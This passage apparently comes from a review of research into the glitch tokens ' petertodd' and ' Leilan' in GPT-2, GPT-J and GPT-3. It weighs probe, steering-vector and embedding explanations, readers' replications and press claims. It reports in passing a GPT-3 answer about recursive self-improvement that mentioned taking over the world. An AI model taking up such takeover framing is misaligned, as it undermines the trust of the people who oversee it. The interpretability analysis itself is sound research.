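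*Exploring the petertodd / Leilan duality in GPT-2 and GPT-J*, a later follow-up, tested GPT-2-small, GPT-2-xl and GPT-J. Each model completed three prompts 250 times each at temperature 1. One prompt was about what the "archetypes" " Leilan" and " petertodd" represent, and the other two each covered one archetype. Three chatbots (Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-4o) then summarised the completions. The follow-up doesn't report how often themes appeared, so its results are the chatbots' general descriptions of the completions.

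For GPT-2-small, Claude Opus described " petertodd" as a male ruler associated with the sun, and " Leilan" as a nurturing woman in a supporting role, associated with the moon. Claude Sonnet instead associated " Leilan" with kings, priests and established power, and " petertodd" with practical skill and change. The data may also have been mixed up, because two of the three summaries published under GPT-2-small refer to GPT-2-xl.

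GPT-2-xl's results were the most similar to GPT-3's. Claude Opus found that " Leilan" was consistently a divine mother linked to fertility and the moon. " petertodd" was mostly an ordinary man, conservative and interested in money, who only sometimes became a villain. In GPT-J, " Leilan" was again often a goddess or priestess, though she could also be a dangerous enchantress. Claude Opus described GPT-J's " petertodd" as forceful and authoritarian, while GPT-4o described an efficient project manager or programmer.

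The chatbots agreed that all three models treated the tokens as opposites, with " Leilan" feminine and spiritual and " petertodd" masculine and practical. But the main prompt strongly invited a contrast, and the word "archetype" probably steered the models towards myth, as in the GPT-3 tests. Claude Sonnet noted that the characters tended to stay the same when the prompt named only one of them, which eases the concern about the invited contrast but not the one about "archetype". The follow-up also reports no comparison with another pair of male-sounding and female-sounding names.

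A different prompt, which each model completed 150 times, may be more informative. The prompt was for a list of twenty English words associated with " petertodd" and didn't mention archetypes. According to the follow-up, these lists contained many more of the hostile and disturbing associations found in GPT-3, along with some clearly connected to the Bitcoin developer. The follow-up presents the lists as word clouds, which show that such words occurred but not exactly how often.

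These results partly conflict with Watkins's 2023 remark that GPT-J did not seem to have GPT-3's associations with " petertodd". He based this on the tokens closest to it in GPT-J's embedding space, which were all innocuous. The nearest token to " Leilan", leaving aside glitch tokens that were close to everything, was " Metatron", a character who is Leilan's ally in some *Puzzle & Dragons* fan fiction. Both findings can be right, because a token's neighbours in the embedding space don't fully determine what the model writes about it.

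Fell had hoped to study the tokens inside GPT-2, but found that the model identified " petertodd" quite well as "a crypto guy", and he believed something similar was true of " Leilan". Another reader used a program to search for prompts that would make GPT-2 write " petertodd" next. The continuations were mostly chat about blockchains and proof of work, sometimes with " gmaxwell" taking part. GPT-2 seems to have learned the token's ordinary use. If it still wrote about a masculine ruler when asked about an "archetype", the prompt probably contributed a good deal to that answer.

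### Points between the tokens

With GPT-J, Watkins could also test points in the embedding space that match no token. In *Mapping the semantic void* (2023), he chose 100 random points at each of 112 distances from the average of all the token embeddings, put each in place of a token, and asked the model for a typical definition. At the average itself, the answer was "a person who is not a member of a group". Farther out, the definitions included royal families, small round holes and yellowish-white objects. Some of GPT-3's definitions of glitch tokens were almost the same as these, which suggests that a model can give recurring answers even for a vector with no learned meaning. Joseph Miller, a reader, objected that Watkins had ignored layer normalisation, a step that rescales vectors to a standard size before the network uses them, so direction may matter more than distance. Watkins replied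 that GPT-J also gave a definition about group membership for an empty string, which involves no invented vector. This makes layer normalisation a less likely cause and the wording of the prompt a more likely one. Another reader asked whether a dictionary-style question was bound to produce such basic concepts. Watkins had tried two other wordings, but both also mentioned a dictionary. Near the average, one of them usually produced "to be" or "to become" instead of a definition about groups, though many of the same themes returned at greater distances. He later examined direction in *Mapping the semantic void III*, and *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* reported many of the same definitions from fifteen other open models, without explaining why.

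## Proposed explanations and the response of readers

Watkins wrote *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon* as an initial report and left theorising for later. Readers offered explanations in the comments, and in January 2024 Watkins proposed his own in *′ petertodd’’s last stand*, calling it "admittedly vague".

### Archetypes as directions

Watkins suggests that GPT-3 learned at least two of Jung's archetypes from its training text. One is a mixture of the Trickster and the Shadow, Jung's term for the side of a personality that a person disowns. The other is the Great Mother. He proposes that each has its own direction in embedding space, and that the two tokens lie close enough to these directions to influence a text, with " petertodd" pulling it towards tyranny and decay and " Leilan" towards kindness and harmony.

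The idea of directions came from his work on GPT-J with Joseph Bloom. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that find a direction along which tokens with some property score higher than others. The probes predicted a token's first letter with more than 97 per cent accuracy across 44,634 tokens. When Watkins pushed the embedding of " broccoli" away from the direction for words starting with B, GPT-J tended to give a different first letter for the word. The model therefore seems to use this direction when it spells.

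Watkins's evidence for archetypes is weaker. He asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, which Tarot card best suited each token, then trained probes on the answers. The probes were so easy to train that he became convinced the embeddings encode archetypes. But in 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can fit almost any random yes-or-no labelling of up to about 8,000 points. An easy fit is therefore weak evidence unless the probe also works on tokens it was not trained on, and Watkins's review gives no such score for the cards. He also expected characters from Shakespeare or *The Simpsons* to work almost as well. If they do, GPT-J has directions for those characters in the same sense as for the cards, and ancient archetypes have no special place in it.

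Watkins compared the two tokens to steering vectors, which Alex Turner and colleagues had described in *Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector* (2023). They recorded a model's internal activity on a short prompt, such as the single word "wedding", and turned it into a vector *v*. While the model wrote about something else, they added *v* to its activations *h* at a chosen layer:

*h*′ = *h* + *c* · *v*,

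where *c* sets the strength. The output then turned to weddings. Watkins was reminded of his animal stories, which tended to turn cruel with " petertodd" and gentle with " Leilan".

The comparison with steering vectors describes the outputs well, but the two methods differ. A researcher can vary the coefficient *c*, reverse the sign of the steering vector *v*, or remove it, all without changing the prompt. A token enters only at the first layer and at its own position in the text, and it also gives the model a name to write about. A story about "Satan and the duck" would turn dark too, and that can be explained without treating "Satan" as a steering vector.

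The hypothesis accounts for the similar mood of " petertodd" texts across jokes, poems and folktales. It fits text-davinci-003's output less well, since that model matched the same token with Melchizedek and the android Data, and it does not explain the run of words beginning with "n". Few of the character lists could have counted against the hypothesis, because a figure who is part Shadow and part Trickster can include Satan, Prometheus and the prankster Q. Without GPT-3's embeddings, nobody outside OpenAI can measure how close either token lies to any direction in the model.

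Watkins asked GPT-4 to write letters about the two tokens in the voice of Carl Jung. He thought the letters matched his own interpretation and were almost independent of it. But he had made the request after a long conversation analysing the outputs, and had asked for Jung's theory of archetypes and a strong sense of the uncanny, so the letters add no independent support for his interpretation. Watkins did not rule out that he was seeing patterns that weren't there.

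### A vector that matches no word

One commenter on the April report proposed an explanation based on the arithmetic of word embeddings. In older systems such as word2vec, subtracting "man" from "woman" and adding the difference to "king" gives a point near "queen". The difference is a vector that matches no word, something like femininity without a context. The commenter guessed that " petertodd" was a similar vector, made up of "antagonist" minus "protagonist", plus a little of both "technology" minus "person" and what words starting with "n" have in common.

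An example with invented numbers shows how such a token could be impossible to repeat. Suppose that embeddings have only three coordinates, for antagonist, technology and word-likeness, and that the model writes the entry with the highest dot product with its input. Let the token be (0.6, 0.2, 0) and "villain" be (0.9, 0.1, 0.8). Then

token · villain = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.56,

token · token = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0 × 0 = 0.40.

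The model outputs "villain" instead of the token. It can repeat an ordinary word such as "villain", because that word scores 1.46 with itself. If the vocabulary also contained the name of a robot villain at (0.7, 0.9, 0.8), that name would score 0.60 with the token and the model would output it instead, much as Ultron repeatedly appeared in Watkins's samples. In general, a word **w** outscores a token **e** whenever ‖**w**‖ cos θ is greater than ‖**e**‖, where θ is the angle between them. Tokens with short embeddings are therefore the most likely to be outscored. A real model has many layers between input and output, so this example shows only that the mechanism is possible.

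The commenter also suggested why glitch tokens might resemble difference vectors. Training moves the embeddings of common words away from the origin but moves rare tokens much less. Difference vectors also tend to lie closer to the origin than words do. This would explain why " petertodd" behaved unlike a word, but not why the model tended to associate it with antagonists.

To test the idea, the commenter gave davinci-instruct-beta examples such as "'bravery' = 'soldier' - 'coward'" and asked it to break down " petertodd" the same way. At temperature 0 it answered "dictator" minus "president" in one run and "antagonist" minus "protagonist" in another. A third run gave "reference" minus "word". When asked to translate the token, the model gave "enemy" in Czech, a phrase for a Holocaust denier in French, and "Feynman" in Chinese. The commenter said the decompositions proved nothing. The model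 was writing text that looked like subtraction, which it can do without subtracting any embeddings, so the decompositions mostly repeat the word associations Watkins had already found.

This explanation covers more of the findings than any other: the failure to repeat the token, the replacement words "tyrant" and "antagonist", the AI theme and the letter "n". But the commenter chose the terms of the sum after seeing the results, and a sum with one term for each observed theme will always fit. The explanation also does not show why text-davinci-003 usually replaced " petertodd" with " Leilan", since a goddess is an unlikely nearest match for an antagonist. The token's innocuous neighbours in GPT-J also count against it.

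### Bitcoin quarrels, game text and Tell Leilan

In a footnote, Watkins suggested how the tokens might have reached their positions. Peter K. Todd's views on how Bitcoin should work had drawn much hostility online, and any hostile posts in the training text could have pushed " petertodd" towards the villains. For " Leilan", he pointed to *Puzzle & Dragons*, whose characters are mostly named after gods and goddesses, and again to Tell Leilan, where people would have worshipped Ishtar.

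Watkins offers this as support for his archetypes, but it could also explain the outputs without them. If a name appears only a few times in a model's training data, mostly in insults or next to goddesses, the model may write insults or write about goddesses without any general representation of the Shadow or the Great Mother. This simpler account fits the cryptocurrency themes, GPT-2's description of " petertodd" as someone involved in crypto, and the Mesopotamian goddess in text-davinci-003's answers. It fits the moon goddess less well, because Ishtar's planet was Venus and the Mesopotamian moon god, Sin, was male.

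The footnote also conflicts with Watkins's introduction to the " Leilan" interviews, which attributed the association to the token's "randomly initialised location". Chance alone is an unlikely cause. The cosine between a random vector and any given direction in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so the two are nearly at right angles. Even the largest cosine among several hundred random vectors would usually be only about 0.05. A chance position would also differ between models, since each starts from new random numbers. The masculine and feminine contrast in both GPT-2 and GPT-J is therefore evidence for a cause in the training text, unless the prompts produced it.

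The Bitcoin quarrels do not explain the AI theme, which did not appear in the outputs for " gmaxwell". They might still explain the villains, but nobody has counted how often the two developers were each insulted in the training text.

### Cryptographic hashes

Another commenter pointed out that the usernames of cryptocurrency developers often appear beside cryptographic hashes, random-looking strings of digits and letters that a program computes from data. A person skips over a hash, but a language model in training has to predict every piece of it. Each hexadecimal digit has 16 equally likely values, so the model can guess right only one time in 16 on average, and a 64-digit hash contains 256 bits that it cannot predict. On this view, the token behaved strangely because the model had learned to expect random-looking text after it.

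A second reader noted that "SmartyHeaderCode", a glitch token in the newer vocabulary, also tends to appear just before hashes. The theory might help explain the unstable answers at temperature 0. Watkins had the impression that glitch tokens made such answers more common by leaving the model less certain, but he did not have time to measure this effect.

But a model that predicts a hash should write hexadecimal, and davinci-instruct-beta wrote about tyrants instead, though it did once answer the prompt 'abase " petertodd"' by counting in hexadecimal. The stories about entropy don't support the theory either, because training on unpredictable text does not teach a model to write about decay. The theory also doesn't explain " Leilan".

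### Random output

The most sceptical commenter suggested that GPT-3 had hardly trained on the token, so it produced more or less random text, and that readers found meaning in this text as they might in Tarot cards.

The counts show that the model was responding consistently to something about the token, not simply producing random output. In the answers about steering civilisation, the gap between " petertodd" and the two comparison names is about 17 times its standard error, if each sample had the usual 250 completions.

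Another commenter claimed that the token's position was random rather than the output, and the objection does not apply to this version. A model gives similar answers each time it receives the same odd vector, so a meaningless position could still produce a consistent character. This fits well with the results from GPT-J's embedding space, where random points produced recurring definitions. A random position does not easily explain why all three GPT-3 models described " Leilan" as a goddess, given that her name does appear among gods in the game.

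The sceptic's point about readers applies more strongly to the memorable passages than to the counts. One reader said that anyone who had done "internal healing work" would recognise " petertodd" as a silent oppressor. Another reader who had done such work did not recognise it. The first then suggested an "inner critic", and the second agreed that it was vaguely like a kind of self-loathing he had sometimes felt. By then the description was broad enough to fit almost anyone. A man whose name includes Peter Todd also wrote in, listing possible links such as his documentary about viruses and his posts about video games. Watkins checked how GPT-3's tokenizer split the man's username and found that the token was not among the pieces.

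### Tests with chosen vectors

A reader pointed out that the antagonist hypothesis can be tested in an open model. A researcher can put a chosen vector where " petertodd" would go in the prompt and see what the model writes. The commenter who proposed the hypothesis agreed, and suggested GPT-J and LLaMA as candidates. A fair comparison would use "antagonist" minus "protagonist", the same vector reversed, and many random vectors of the same length, all with the same prompts. If the random vectors produced villains just as often, the antagonist direction would not explain the villains.

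Watkins did the technical part of this with GPT-J when he altered " broccoli" and sampled random points, but he was studying spelling and definitions. His January 2024 review reports no run with an antagonist vector. The experiments therefore show that the method works but do not test the hypothesis.

The reader who recommended Llama 2 70B had suggested making new glitch tokens, either from untrained vocabulary entries or by feeding the model random noise in place of a token. A few hundred such tokens would show how often a meaningless vector produces descriptions of a villain or a goddess, a baseline missing from Watkins's results. They would not test the theory about Bitcoin quarrels, because the model would not have been trained on any text containing them. Testing that theory would require briefly training one new token on hostile posts and another on neutral posts, then comparing the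 two. Watkins does not report making any new tokens in his review, and the later follow-up with GPT-2 and GPT-J used the two original tokens, which were already in those models' vocabularies.

One commenter predicted that every language model would have a token that behaved like " petertodd", whatever its spelling, because the concept behind it mattered so much to human language. Martin Fell tried a newer glitch token, " ForCanBeConverted", in the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 family and got formulaic stories with an odd word inserted, such as "impossible" or "innovate". This is weak, indirect evidence against the prediction, though Fell thought training with human feedback might have made these models less inventive.

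### How readers received the work

Watkins hoped that the dark material in his April report would alarm people and perhaps help the campaign to slow AI development. By his own account, the material failed to do this, apart from a few comments calling it terrifying. Many readers enjoyed it instead. One valued it for building intuition about embedding spaces and thought such thorough, exploratory description was under-appreciated. Another called the later work "digital mysticism" and said they had no idea how to assess it. A third suggested that a model that did poorly on safety tests might do better by asking what " Leilan" would do.

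Anyone with an account could run the same prompts while the models were available, and other people did, so the accusation that Watkins and Rumbelow had invented their findings does not hold up. One reader posted results from davinci-instruct-beta at temperature 0, using prompts Watkins had not tried. When asked what " petertodd" would prefer, the model produced "I WOULD PREFER THAT YOU STOP ASKING ME QUESTIONS." Other answers were in Kannada, Gujarati or Malayalam. The same reader got the model to repeat the token, which shows that its failure to do so depended on the prompt. These results confirm the erratic behaviour but not the archetypes. For example, when the reader asked about recursive self-improvement, the answer mentioned taking over the world, but another commenter replied that the topic leads there anyway.

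Academic researchers have mostly studied glitch tokens as a technical fault, rather than the characters GPT-3 produced in response to them. *Fishing for Magikarp* is named after the first famous glitch token, but neither it nor the later detection studies examine whether a token leads a model to include a goddess in a story.

### Press and religious-studies coverage

Wider coverage gave more attention to the goddess " Leilan". In *Glitchcraft*, an article for the newsletter *Ecstatic Integration*, Prideaux (2025) describes a "self-generated religion" with devotees, a possible HBO documentary and its own cryptocurrency. He also interviewed Watkins, who compared GPT-3 to a crystal made from all of humanity's stories. Watkins described " Leilan" in terms of hyperstition, the philosopher Nick Land's idea of fictions that become real as people act on them.

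Religion Watch's *Self-generated spirituality by AI?* (2025) repeats the report of devotees and adds that the story had attracted cryptocurrency speculators by late 2024, when a Leilan coin existed. But it summarizes Prideaux's article, so the two are not independent sources. It gives no number of devotees or trading figures for the coin. A coin would show that speculators liked the story, but would not be evidence that anyone worshipped the goddess.

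Both pieces also wrongly credit ChatGPT. The introduction to Prideaux's article attributes the two figures to it, although the article itself correctly discusses GPT-3. Religion Watch attributes the findings to ChatGPT throughout and calls text-davinci-003 another version of it. ChatGPT did write some of the early poems, but Watkins's main evidence came from the three GPT-3 models. Watkins obtained the figures with thousands of prompts, some of which asked for an archetype by name, so Prideaux is also wrong to write that they emerged "unprompted".

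Religion Watch also cites Beth Singler, who studies religion and AI at the University of Zurich. She argues that AI spirituality could spread widely because anyone can repeat the prompts and have a direct experience without a priest, but that this ease also makes such movements volatile. Her argument only partly fits the " Leilan" case, because nobody can now repeat the original prompts on GPT-3.

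Watkins published the " Leilan" transcripts, which people can still share, and suggested that developers could use them to fine-tune future models. He wasn't sure whether this would bring out an archetype or just teach a model to play a part. Publication also complicates any later test, since a newer model might describe Leilan as a mother goddess simply because its training data included Watkins's posts.
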